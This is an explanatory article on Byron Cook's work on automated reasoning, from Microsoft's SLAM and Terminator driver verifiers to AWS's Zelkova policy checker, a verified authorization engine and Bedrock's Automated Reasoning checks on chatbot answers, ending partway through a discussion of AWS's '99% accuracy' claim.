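# Byron Cook and the case for mathematical proof in cloud security and AI

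## Cook's work on proving programs correct before Amazon, to 2014

Byron Cook is an American computer scientist, a vice president and distinguished scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a professor at University College London. He specializes in automated reasoning, the use of algorithms to search for and check proofs in mathematical logic. He argues that such proofs can justify trust in software in ways that testing alone cannot. He first made this argument about operating systems, then about cloud computing, and lately about AI agents.

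Cook's argument for mathematical proof developed from tools he worked on at Microsoft between 2002 and 2014. Two of them, SLAM and Terminator, are also the easiest introduction to the subject.

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking what happens. Testing finds errors, but in general it cannot guarantee that none remain, as Fuhs (2022) notes in *Automated Termination and Complexity Analysis of Programs*. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A proof works from the program's text and can cover all the inputs at once, because a formula can represent an infinite set. In a 2026 interview with Software Engineering Daily, Cook gave the example "x is less than y", which describes every pair of integers in which the first is smaller.

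Formal verification means proving that a program satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement in logic of what the program must or must not do. The proof covers only what the specification covers, so a printer driver that provably never misuses the operating system may still print the wrong output. The proof also depends on assumptions about everything outside the program, such as the compiler and the processor. A tool is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, given those assumptions.

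### SLAM and the rules for device drivers

*SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) traces SLAM to conversations at the end of 1999 between Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani, two Microsoft researchers. They chose to work on device drivers, the software that connects Windows to a printer, a disk or a network card. Most drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a badly written one can crash the whole machine.

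Cook told Software Engineering Daily that in the early 2000s drivers caused 85% of operating-system crashes, but *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006), which he co-wrote, gives that figure only for Windows XP. The figure goes back to *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2005), which cites a private communication from a Microsoft vice president in 2003. Microsoft's *Crash Dump Analysis*, a blog post on crash reports up to April 2004, attributed 70% of crashes to third-party drivers and left another 15% unexplained, while a research page at the University of Wisconsin–Madison quotes a Microsoft figure of 89% for drivers. The best check from outside the company is *Windows XP Kernel Crash Analysis* (Ganapathi, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2006), which used crash data from volunteers' computers and found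 that poorly written driver code was the predominant cause. The exact percentage is uncertain, but drivers seem to have caused most of the crashes.

One rule for Windows drivers concerns locks. A lock keeps two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at the same time, and a driver must take it and release it in strict alternation. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues work through a simplified piece of driver code that amounts to this:

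```
repeat
    take the lock
    old := packets
    if a request is waiting
        release the lock
        handle the request
        packets := packets + 1
until packets = old
release the lock
```

The code obeys the rule, though the reason isn't immediately obvious, and SLAM establishes this automatically. It first encodes the rule in the program by adding a variable that records whether the driver holds the lock, and an error point that execution reaches if the driver takes a lock it already holds or releases one it doesn't hold. The driver obeys the rule exactly when execution can never reach the error point.

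SLAM then replaces the program with a simpler one that has the same loops, branches and calls, but whose only variables are true/false facts. At the start there is only one such fact, whether the driver holds the lock. Where the real code tests a condition that this fact doesn't settle, the simpler program may take either branch. A driver of 100,000 lines with one true/false fact has about 200,000 combinations of line and value, few enough for a computer to search them all. The simpler program can do everything the real one can do and more, so if none of its paths reaches the error point, no path of the real program does either.

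The first search returns an error path in which the program takes the lock, finds no request waiting, repeats the loop and takes the lock again. SLAM tests that path against the real code by turning its steps into a logical formula and checking whether any values of the variables satisfy it. No values do, because if no request was waiting, `packets` never changed, so it still equals `old` and the loop has to stop. The contradiction shows that the missing fact was whether `packets` equals `old`. SLAM adds this as a second true/false variable, builds a new simplified program and searches again, and this time no path leads to the error point.

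The proof relies on an inductive invariant, a statement that is true when a loop starts and stays true after each pass. Here the invariant is "whenever a pass begins, the lock is free". The lock is free before the first pass, and any pass that leads to another must have changed `packets`, so it went through the branch that releases the lock. The invariant therefore holds for any number of passes. Finding invariants is much of the difficulty of verification, and researchers now also use language models to do it. SLAM's advance was to find the facts it needed automatically, from its own failed attempts.

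SLAM's cycle of simplifying, searching and adding facts may never end. Ball, Bounimova and colleagues (2010) point out that no algorithm can solve the underlying problem in every case, and that when SLAM runs out of time or memory, the last error path it holds is a false alarm. This was rare on large classes of drivers. Ball, Levin and Rajamani (2011), in *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, report that SLAM gave a definite result more than 96% of the time.

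Cook joined the Windows division in August 2002 to help turn the SLAM prototype into a product, Static Driver Verifier. He had a first degree from Evergreen State College, was finishing a doctorate at the Oregon Graduate Institute, and had spent several years at Prover Technology working on tools for verifying hardware and aircraft systems. When he joined, SLAM had run on only about twenty drivers. Ball, Cook and colleagues describe an autumn of "descent into chaos", in which Cook found kinds of rules that the tool handled badly, rewrote modules with Vladimir Levin, a new colleague from Bell Labs, and spent weeks persuading Windows managers to assign a tester. Ball and Rajamani came up with the central idea of SLAM, and Cook helped make it usable by driver developers who knew no logic.

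Besides SLAM, the product needed a set of rules and a simplified model of the Windows kernel. In the model, any call might succeed or fail, so that the analysis would cover the rare failures that testers have trouble provoking. The 2006 paper illustrates the value of this with a bug in Windows XP's parallel-port driver. If a user undocked a laptop while Windows was closing the port, the driver could hand back the same request twice, with possibly disastrous effects on memory. The bug had survived code reviews and extensive testing.

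The tool reported 206 defects in 126 drivers that had been in use for years. The team investigated 65 of the reports with the drivers' developers and confirmed 53 (82%) as real defects; the other 141 had not yet been investigated when the paper appeared. The results were better by Windows 7. Microsoft ran the tool on its own drivers after all its other checks had finished, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. On drivers that used the older Windows interface, 90% of its reports were correct and 3.5% of its checks gave no result. On drivers that used the newer interface, whose designers had changed parts of it to make the rules easier to state, the figures were 98% and 0.04%.

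All these numbers come from the people who built the tool, though Microsoft chose to fix every bug the tool found in the company's drivers, which is some evidence that the bugs were worth fixing. Ball, Levin and Rajamani also concede that they have no reliable data on third-party drivers, which accounted for 70% of the crashes in Microsoft's own count. The record shows that the tool found bugs other methods missed, but not how many crashes it prevented.

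Finding bugs does not require proof either. Two other Microsoft tools, PREfix and PREfast, did not try to cover every path through a program, yet they found more than 12% of all the bugs that Microsoft fixed before it shipped Windows Server 2003. If SLAM found nothing, by contrast, then no path broke the rule, provided that the rule and the stand-in for Windows were right. In the 2006 study, every false alarm the team examined came from a mistake in one or the other, and the opposite kind of mistake could let a faulty driver through. Writing the rules was also slow. "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules," one senior manager remarked. This changed with practice. Of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version, verification experts wrote only 60, and engineers and interns wrote or reworked the rest.

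### Terminator and the word "eventually"

SLAM checks safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation appears within a finite stretch of the program's execution. But a driver that takes a lock and then loops forever freezes the machine without ever violating the rule of strict alternation.

Cook told Software Engineering Daily that he came to the problem of termination, meaning whether a program always finishes, in a carpool. A Windows kernel developer who rode with him kept saying that if one thing happened in the kernel, another should "eventually" happen. Cook realized that these were questions about termination. A request goes unanswered forever only if the program can keep running without reaching the answer, so proving that no such endless run exists proves that the request will be answered.

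Termination has a bad reputation among programmers because it is the standard example of an undecidable problem, one that no algorithm can answer correctly, in finite time, for every input. The result follows from work that Alan Turing published in 1936. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text, then loops forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave.

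Cook says, "You have to cut a corner somewhere." He required every answer to be correct but allowed the tool to answer "unknown." A tool that always answered "unknown" would meet that standard but be useless. A tool's usefulness therefore depends on how often it fails to answer on programs that people actually write, which is an engineering question that the theorem does not settle.

Turing himself had proposed the classic way of proving that a loop ends, in 1949. Find a ranking function, a quantity that falls on every pass and cannot fall forever. A whole number that never drops below zero will do. The trouble lies in finding one, as this small loop shows:

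```
while x > 0 and y > 0
    either  x := x - 1  and  y := any whole number
    or      y := y - 1
```

Something outside the program, such as a user, decides which line runs and what the new `y` is. The loop always ends, because `x` can fall only a finite number of times and `y` can only count down between those falls. Yet no ranking function with whole-number values exists. Suppose one gave the value 10 when `x` is 2 and `y` is 1. The first line can now set `x` to 1 and `y` to 11, and the function must drop to 9 or less. But from there the second line can run ten times before `y` reaches 1, and the function must fall each time, so it must have been at least 10. Any other starting value leads to the same contradiction if the new `y` is large enough. In effect, a whole-number ranking function limits in advance how many passes remain, and this loop has no such limit until the user has chosen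 `y`.

Turing's method can still work with a more elaborate ordering, which compares `x` first and `y` only if there is a tie, the way a dictionary orders words. For a large program, finding the right ordering of many quantities is hard. Terminator uses a looser kind of argument, a list of quantities joined by "or", which Cook's co-authors Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko had developed. For this loop, the list is "`x` fell or `y` fell", where the quantity that fell was above zero beforehand.

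For this looser argument to work, the "or" statement must hold between the start and end of every possible sequence of passes, not just a single pass. In a different loop, one line might lower `x` by 1 and raise `y` by 1, while the other does the opposite. Every pass lowers one of the numbers, but the loop can go from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, back to 5 and 5, and so on forever. It fails the condition because neither number is lower after those two passes. The first loop meets the condition. If a sequence includes its first line even once, `x` is lower at the end, because nothing raises `x`. Otherwise only the second line ran, and `y` is lower.

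The stricter check is enough because of a theorem by the mathematician Frank Ramsey. If a loop passed the check and still ran forever, every pair of moments in that run could be labeled "`x` fell" or "`y` fell", according to which variable fell between the earlier moment and the later one. Ramsey's theorem guarantees an infinite series of moments in which every pair has the same label. Along that series, either `x` or `y` would keep falling forever while remaining a whole number above zero, which is impossible.

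Terminator builds the list by trial and error. It begins with an empty list, so any pass through the loop counts as a violation, and the checker might return the pass that lowers `y`. A separate routine finds that `y` is a ranking function for that path and adds it to the list. The next violation is a pass that lowers `x` and raises `y`, so the routine adds `x`, and the third check succeeds. To cover sequences of every length, the tool adds variables to the program that save the values of `x` and `y` at an arbitrary moment, and an error point that execution reaches if neither value has fallen on some later pass. SLAM was built to check whether execution can reach such a point, so Cook could build a termination prover largely from existing parts.

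In *Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (2006), Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko used Terminator to check whether each routine that Windows calls in a driver always returns. They ran it on the 23 Windows drivers that Microsoft used to test Static Driver Verifier, the largest of which had 35,000 lines. The tool found 8 bugs, which Windows developers confirmed. One was in a driver for serial devices, which read data in a loop until it had enough. If the device below it reported success but delivered zero bytes, the loop never ended. Terminator's evidence for this bug was a path of 2,531 steps.

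The tool also reported 65 bugs that weren't there, about eight for each real one. It reported no bugs in seven drivers. The false alarms don't make its proofs unsound, but a developer had to sort through them. Cook and colleagues say only that most were easy to recognize. In *Terminator* (2006), the same team reports running times from 5 seconds to 44 hours, with three of the 23 drivers taking more than a day.

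Most of the false alarms came from loops that walk along linked lists, in which each record points to the next. Terminator could detect that a counter was falling but could not track how much of a list was left. Cook recalled in 2026, though, that drivers had suited the method partly because their data structures were simple, and gave linked lists as an example. Operations on individual bits also caused problems. Other gaps remained in the field for years, including multiplication of variables and programs that run several threads at once.

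A proof that a loop ends also depends on its assumptions about numbers. Suppose a loop starts with `x` at 10 and subtracts 2^32 for as long as `x` exceeds 9. If `x` is an ideal integer, the loop ends after one pass. In a 32-bit variable, the subtraction wraps round to 10 and the loop never ends, so a correct proof about ideal integers would not apply to the machine.

DARPA, the US defense research agency where Cook has worked part-time since October 2024, describes Terminator in its profile *Byron Cook* as a breakthrough against the prevailing opinion that automatic termination proving was impossible. Cook makes a narrower claim in his own papers. He cites earlier tools that proved termination for logic programs, functional programs and systems of rewriting rules, and claims that Terminator was the first to do so for large C programs with pointers and nested loops. T2, a later open-source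 tool from the same project, also handles properties in temporal logic, the logic of statements about order and time. One such property is that a driver that takes a lock eventually releases it, which is the half of the lock rule that SLAM could not check.

### From research to Amazon

Cook next applied the same methods to genetic regulatory pathways, the networks through which genes switch one another on and off, and took the same attitude to undecidability. The models biologists brought him tended to have a certain shape and size and to raise a certain kind of question. By his account, a tool made for those models could answer about 95% of the time and report that it had no answer in the rest. He draws the general lesson that, since nobody can solve the whole problem, one has to work closely with people who have a particular version of it and learn what theirs looks like.

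Cook won the Roger Needham Award, a British prize for computer science research, in 2009, and gave his prize lecture on "Proving that programs eventually do something good". By June 2014 the *WST proceedings* (2014), from a workshop on termination, listed him at both Microsoft Research and University College London, where he is still a professor. He became a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2019, and the academy's *Professor Byron Cook FREng* credits him with helping to move formal verification from academic hypothesis into industrial use.

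Cook told Software Engineering Daily that he left research because he had "written all the research papers" and wondered "how much more can I do in this ivory tower". He wanted "more breathtaking impact", talked to several possible employers, and chose AWS, where he founded the Automated Reasoning Group. He thinks the company saw little risk in hiring him, since he was only one person and it could let him go if the idea didn't work.

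## The case for proof in cloud security, 2014 to 2022

After joining AWS in 2014, Cook talked to colleagues, read documents and listed the company's top 20 security concerns, some of them close calls. He chose four or five that resembled his earlier work, including the access policies that customers write, their virtual networks, low-level code such as cryptography, and the protocols that keep secrets safe and available across many machines. Then, as he told Software Engineering Daily, he "hired a few of my friends". He thought one success would justify the group.

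Someone advised Cook early on to build a "moonshot ladder", which meant delivering something every three to six months that was useful to people who knew nothing about the larger plan. He says the projects his group could break into small steps did well, while the others languished until the group had earned more trust. By October 2018 the group had more than 20 members, according to AdaCore's *Amazon Relies on Formal Methods for the Security of AWS* (2018).

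Other engineers brought formal methods to AWS before Cook did. They used TLA+, a language for describing a system's design precisely enough to check it, and published an account of the work in April 2015. Brooker and Desai write in *Leveraging Formal and Semi-formal Methods* that TLA+ exposed subtle bugs early in development.

Some people at AWS doubted that Cook's group would be useful. Cook answered directly to Stephen Schmidt, then AWS's chief information security officer, according to Pavlus (2025) in *The Hallucination Slayer*, a Fast Company profile that the software vendor Kognitos reposted as *How Amazon fights AI hallucinations with formal reasoning*. Eric Brandwine, then an engineer working on AWS security, thought of Cook as a mad scientist and challenged many of his ideas. Small early results won the skeptics over, including the discovery of a vulnerability in the Key Management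 Service, which controls how customers safeguard their data with encryption keys. James Hamilton, another senior Amazon engineer, says that some of the bugs had "been there for years and never been found by our best experts". These are the recollections of Amazon employees, and the profile doesn't give the flaw's severity. Still, a bug is easier to accept than a proof because engineers can confirm it without knowing any logic.

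### Starting with policies and networks

Shortly before he moved to Amazon, Cook had coffee with Ken McMillan, another verification researcher, who joked that he would love to get out of program verification. The idea stuck with Cook. Proofs about loops require invariants and ranking functions, which no algorithm can always find. Cook's first tools for customers avoided this difficulty by analyzing network settings and access policies instead of programs. An access policy is a set of rules stating who may do what to a cloud resource. Questions about these policies and settings are decidable, unlike questions about whether programs terminate.

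Customers also wanted such tools. Cook recalls in *The Great Security Update*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that they loved the flexibility of AWS's policy language but disliked not knowing whether they had used it correctly.

Suppose a company keeps its payroll files in AWS. It wants people to read them only if they use the company's account, A, and are also on the office network, N. Someone writes two rules:

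```
allow reading if the account is A
allow reading if the network is N
```

Each rule looks like a restriction. But AWS grants a request if any rule allows it and no rule denies it, so the two together mean "the account is A *or* the network is N". To test the policy, add the thing that should never happen, a permitted request from outside account A:

```
(account = A or network = N) and account ≠ A
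```

A solver searches for values that make this formula true, and it finds some: account B, network N. Anyone on the office network can read the payroll, whichever account they use. The remedy is to put both conditions in one rule:

```
allow reading if the account is A and the network is N
```

The formula to test becomes "account = A and network = N and account ≠ A". No values can satisfy it, since the account would have to be both A and not A. Because the account and network are variables, this result covers every possible request and proves that the policy never admits an account other than A.

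Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe Zelkova, the tool that Cook's group built for AWS policies, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova turns a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. It passes the formula to SMT solvers, which can handle text, numbers and network addresses as well as true/false values. Zelkova can also compare two policies by looking for a request that the first allows and the second doesn't. A customer can therefore write a security requirement as another policy, without learning any logic, and check whether the real policy allows any request that the requirement doesn't.

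One of their examples shows why it helps to work from a policy's meaning. A message queue accepts messages from anyone if every source listed in the request is `mytopic`. A request that lists no source meets this condition, because it has no source that could fail the check, so anyone in the world can send messages to the queue. A checker that looks only for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard with no condition attached, could easily miss this.

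Decidable questions can still take a very long time to answer. Policies may contain wildcards, which make the problem PSPACE-complete, and every known method for such problems can take exponentially long in the worst case. Real policies turned out to be much easier. Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. If it runs out of time or can't handle something in a policy, it returns "unknown".

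Even so, general-purpose solvers sometimes failed on questions a person can answer quickly. Two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, could not determine whether any text fits the pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`, where a star stands for any run of characters. No text does, because the first pattern requires an "a" followed by four "b"s, while the second requires only three "b"s after the "a". AWS extended Z3 with a method designed for such patterns, and Zelkova runs the extended version alongside Z3 and CVC4 and takes the first answer.

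Cook told SiliconANGLE (2019) that solvers were "getting better and better" and could handle problems with tens of millions of variables. Amazon worked with the academic researchers behind cvc5, the successor to CVC4. According to Amazon Science's *Neha Rungta's 2022 CAV keynote* (2022), AWS kept CVC4 when it added cvc5, because replacing CVC4 risked doubling the time some queries took.

### Products built on these tools

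Customers use Zelkova through other products. One is S3 Block Public Access, which prevents them from accidentally opening their stored files to the whole internet and is based on Zelkova, according to SoS-VO's *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*. Its proof that a file isn't public is only as good as its mathematical definition of "public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes the definition AWS chose: a policy should name a limited set of trusted accounts, networks or users, and it is public if it lets in anyone else. This definition is hard to apply to network addresses, because a policy can look public if each address it admits counts as a separate trusted party.

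AWS staff presented the recently launched IAM Access Analyzer in SoS-VO's *One-click Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020). Few customers know how to write a specification, so the tool finds who has access and lets the customer identify which of that access was intended. For the faulty payroll policy, it could list "account A, from any network" and "any account, from network N", and the second entry would reveal the mistake. The tool keeps such lists short by using predicate abstraction, the technique SLAM used to reduce a driver to a few true/false facts.

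Customers can use VPC Reachability Analyzer to check connections in virtual networks, such as whether a machine on the internet can reach a database. The answer may depend on many routes, gateways and firewalls. Tiros, an earlier tool from Cook's group, powered a similar feature in Amazon Inspector, which looks for security weaknesses. One way to answer such questions is to write the settings as facts and rules, such as "if X can reach Y, and Y forwards traffic to Z, then X can reach Z", and have a program derive every consequence. Amazon also applies such analysis to its own networks. *Using mathematics to validate network configurations* (DaCosta, 2026) describes checks on deployed networks that reduce the risk of sensitive data leaking from one partition to another.

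In 2018, AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. By 2022 AWS was making a billion solver calls a day, up from a thousand about five years earlier. NWQuantum's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* gives roughly the same daily figure for cvc5 alone, across several products. Solver calls outnumber customers' questions because Zelkova sends each question to several solvers, and AWS's internal auditing tools scan the same resources repeatedly. The totals show that AWS depends on these tools, but not how many leaks they have prevented.

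Some evidence for the value of proof comes from outside Amazon. Stedi, a software company that stores its customers' data on AWS, needed to prove that its staff could never read that data. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes how the company built its own checker for AWS policies on top of Z3.

### Proofs about Amazon's own code

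A proof about a policy is worth little if the software that enforces the policy interprets it differently. Cook's group and its colleagues therefore also worked on the code that AWS itself runs.

One early target was s2n, Amazon's open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The group proved properties of its handshake, the exchange in which two computers agree on how to encrypt their connection. This code does have loops, so the proof needs inductive invariants, but Cook says the tools find them automatically. Loops in cryptographic code tend to be simple and rarely work on complicated data structures. As with device drivers at Microsoft, the group had picked a kind of program that suited its methods.

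The policy interpreter, the program that decides whether to allow each request, was a bigger job. More than 200 AWS services call it, together over a billion times a second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues explain that the old version had been in use for about a decade, and that its engineers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that a complex change was safe. In 2019 the team decided it needed more assurance. It wrote a new version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and translated it into Java. The implementation is 2,751 lines long. The specification and proofs take 11,570 lines, and another 1,557 describe how the Java libraries are supposed to behave.

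To write the specification, the team studied the old program and its documentation and described what the program did. They then proved 52 general statements about this description, including that a "deny" rule always overrides an "allow" rule. Cook told The Cognitive Revolution that "correct" here means correct according to the definition of the policy language that his group had written for the customer tools. If the specification matches that definition, a customer who proves something with Access Analyzer can expect AWS to enforce it.

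The team tested the new interpreter as well as proving that it matched the specification. They ran it alongside the old one on real requests throughout 2023 and found unusual cases that the specification had described wrongly. The proof could not have exposed these errors, because it only compared the program with the specification. It took eight versions before the two interpreters agreed on a sample of 10^15 requests, and AWS switched to the new one in early 2024. The proof therefore shows that the new program does what the old one did, as far as the specification describes it correctly, but not that the old behavior was always what customers wanted.

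The new interpreter was also three times as fast. AWS (2024) put the improvement at 65% in a talk on the project, which agrees if 65% is the share of time saved, since taking 35% of the time means running about 2.9 times as fast. Cook has since argued that verified code often runs faster than the code it replaces. This is plausible because engineers hesitate to optimize a program that guards everyone's data, and a proof that the optimized version gives the same answers removes much of the risk. But this project is weak support for "often", because it is only one case and the team had also rewritten the whole program and tuned it on real traffic, which might have made it faster without any proof.

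### How much "provable security" promises

Cook set out the wider argument in a keynote in Oxford in July 2018, *Formal Reasoning about the Security of Amazon Web Services* (University of Oxford, 2018). His argument started from AWS's rapid growth. The company had released about 80 significant services and features in 2011 and 1,430 in 2017, and its security team reviewed them all. Cook argued that proof could help AWS keep up this pace while becoming more secure. A computer can repeat a proof whenever the code changes, and a proof makes clear what has and hasn't been secured. Engineers can also prove things about a design before anyone writes the code.

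His figures for 2017 are harder to interpret. The security team used formal verification 76% more often than the year before and found 45% more problems with it before launch, which is about 18% fewer per use. Perhaps the systems were getting safer, or perhaps the team had started with the riskiest ones.

In a 2019 interview with AWS, Cook said a small team there could achieve a lot, because proving one widely used component correct benefits everyone who relies on it. He recalled that when he demonstrated his driver tools to executives years earlier, they asked whether 5,000 machines would help him do more proofs. They would have, but he declined because of the work of managing them. On AWS, he said, anyone could have thousands of machines running in five minutes. But he admitted that formal verification was "not yet an industrial standard", because the tools were either hard to use or weak.

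By 2022, the emphasis had shifted to tools customers could already use. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, urged customers to try Access Analyzer, Block Public Access and Reachability Analyzer when he introduced an interview with Cook in *Curious about automated reasoning*, on All Things Distributed.

AWS calls its approach "provable security", which could be taken as a promise that a system is secure. AWS went further in an early post on Zelkova, telling customers that they "no longer need to think about what questions to ask" about their policies. Cook has since been more cautious. He says that even with a perfect tool that can answer any question about a program, someone might ask 5,000 questions and like all the answers, and the next question could still reveal something bad. Access Analyzer suggests things to look at, but the customer still has to recognize which access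 is a mistake.

Assumptions also limit what a proof can guarantee. Someone could prove the processor correct instead of assuming it, but only by assuming something about physics. "You're only ever raising assurance," Cook says. He had warned in 2018 that verification projects often make unrealistic assumptions and later forget them. One example he gave was that no stray particle will ever strike a chip and corrupt its memory.

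In Cook's experience, the specification causes the most trouble. Many compliance rules require that "all data at rest is encrypted". Such a rule has to specify which encryption methods count, because even a toy cipher from a cereal box is a form of encryption. "At rest" is also ambiguous, because data that keeps circulating through a network may never reach a disk, and people can disagree about whether the rule covers it. To prove anything, engineers have to list the storage systems and encryption functions they mean, which makes the statement narrower than the one the auditor started with.

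People also argue about the results. Cook says that if he shows three engineers an apparent bug, one typically agrees it is a bug, while the other two insist it could never happen in practice. Often the only way to settle the argument is to build a working attack.

Finally, a proof applies to one version of a program, and cloud software changes constantly. Cook wrote in 2018 that keeping a proof up to date takes more time than finding it. Some of this work has nothing to do with errors in the code. Renaming a variable from `x` to `y` can disturb a solver's search so much that a proof that took three seconds now takes 400, or never finishes. The engineers on the policy interpreter had the same problem and had to adopt stricter working habits to contain it. The proofs for s2n have been easier to maintain. Galois, which worked on them with Cook's group, reports in *Proving Amazon's s2n correct*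 that they run again after every change to the code and often still hold.

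## Checking chatbot answers against written rules, since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 company boards wanted a plan for generative AI. Cook told The Cognitive Revolution that this changed what customers asked AWS. They had asked whether their access policies and networks were set up correctly, and now they asked whether their chatbots' answers were correct. The change also made Cook's work easier to explain. He said in ITWeb's *The science of being certain* (2025) that for most of his career he had struggled to describe it to anyone who wasn't deeply technical, but by then people had "seen for themselves incorrect answers to questions".

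Cook thought his group already had much of what it needed to check chatbot answers. He considers a leave policy, such as the rules of the US Family and Medical Leave Act, very similar to an access policy for stored files. Both turn facts about a person and a request into a yes or a no, so a solver that can cover every possible request to read a file can also cover every possible employee. But English, unlike AWS's policy language, has no exact definition, so a language model has to translate both the policy and the chatbot's answer into logic before a solver can check the answer.

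### Turning a document into rules

The resulting product, Automated Reasoning checks, is part of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards that AWS sells for applications built on language models. AWS announced a preview on December 3, 2024, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*. It made the product generally available on August 6, 2025, as announced in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

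Cook and his colleagues call the method neurosymbolic, meaning that it combines neural networks, such as language models, with logical tools, such as solvers. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that Cook co-wrote, outlines the method. Another version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains it in detail.

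A company uploads a document, and a language model works through it passage by passage. The model writes variables, each with a description in English, and rules that connect them. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

The Family and Medical Leave Act makes a small example. To qualify for leave, an employee must have worked for the employer for at least 12 months, and for at least 1,250 hours during the past 12 months. Leaving aside a further condition about the employer's size, a good translation needs two numbers, `months` and `hours`, a true/false variable, `eligible`, and one rule:

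```
eligible exactly when months ≥ 12 and hours ≥ 1,250
```

The word "exactly" matters because it rules out other ways of becoming eligible. In *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, AWS recommends writing most rules in the form "if … then …". With the rule "if months ≥ 12 and hours ≥ 1,250, then eligible", a solver could confirm that a long-serving employee qualifies. It could not refute the claim that a new employee qualifies, because the rule doesn't say that these conditions are the only way to qualify. Refuting that claim would require a second rule, "if eligible, then months ≥ 12 and hours ≥ 1,250".

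The company then has to check the translation. Cook says that throughout his career, a logician would go through examples with an expert in biology or railway switching until the expert stopped finding mistakes. The product automates much of the logician's part. The solver finds corner cases that the rules allow, such as an employee with exactly 12 months and 1,250 hours, and the expert says whether each one is right. If one is wrong, the expert explains why in ordinary English, and a language model revises the rules. Experts can also read the rules in stilted English, which the software produces from fixed templates because a language model could introduce new errors.

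AWS's changes in 2026 mostly concerned this review. In February, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* announced links from rules to the passages they came from. In June, *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* announced two tools. One works out what changes a policy needs to pass the customer's own tests, and the other rewrites unclear variable descriptions. The first tool saves work but makes the choice of tests more important.

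### Checking an answer

Suppose an employee with 14 months of service and 900 hours in the past year asks about family leave, and the chatbot replies that they qualify. A language model turns the question into facts, `months = 14` and `hours = 900`, and the reply into a claim, `eligible`. The solver then looks for a situation in which the rules, the facts and the claim are all true, and for another in which the rules and facts are true but the claim is false. Which of these it finds determines the result:

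| Facts in the question | Can "you qualify" be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months, 1,300 hours | Yes | No | Proved |
| 14 months, 900 hours | No | Yes | Refuted |
| 14 months, hours not given | Yes, with 1,300 hours | Yes, with 900 hours | Undetermined |

When the result is undetermined, the product returns both situations. Here they differ only in the hours, so the chatbot can ask for the hours or add the condition to its answer.

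A solver is most useful when rules interact. An and colleagues describe a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of value, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. The park then adds a 10% tax. A senior asks whether $35.40 is enough in the low season, and a chatbot says no. The solver found that this answer was wrong. The price with the full discount is $35.75, but a senior who accepts the smaller discount and uses $15 of credits pays $35.34 in total. Two Anthropic models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer correct.

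The language model can also misread the question. An employee might write, "I've been here a year, 25 hours a week." One model could record this as 25 hours and another as 1,300, and only the second figure makes the employee eligible. The product therefore has three models translate each question and answer, and the solver compares the meaning of the translations, not their form. By default, all three must agree before the product gives a verdict. If they don't, it returns the competing readings, and the chatbot can ask the employee which one is right, which Cook calls "a form of active listening".

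All of this guards only against errors in translating the question and answer. Suppose the language model missed the hours requirement when it translated the document, and wrote "eligible exactly when months ≥ 12". The solver would then prove that the employee with 900 hours qualifies, and the proof would be valid even though the rule was wrong.

Some mistakes in the policy would trigger a warning. If the policy had no variable for hours, the product would probably list "900 hours" as something it couldn't translate. If the variable existed but no rule used it, an automatic check would flag it. But if the model had written 125 hours instead of 1,250, neither warning would appear, and someone would have to catch the mistake by testing or reading the rules. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS gives the example of a student who hands in homework late with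 a fake doctor's note. The product might approve this if no variable records whether the note is fake. AWS also says the product only reports its findings, so the customer's application has to decide whether to block an answer.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS promoted the general release with a blog post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, which doesn't describe any test that supports the figure. The release announcement claimed up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and AWS was still using the figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*. Cook told The Cognitive Revolution that the remaining doubt comes from translation. He said assurance is relatively high when several translations agree, and "that's why we're 99%, not 100%".

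An and colleagues do report a test, but their 99% figure isn't accuracy in the usual sense. They started from ConditionalQA, a public dataset of questions about policy documents, in which many answers hold only under certain conditions. They assembled 377 correct answers and 186 that a checker should not approve. They made most of the 186 by altering correct answers, for example by removing a necessary condition. The product translated the documents without human review and judged each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions in total.

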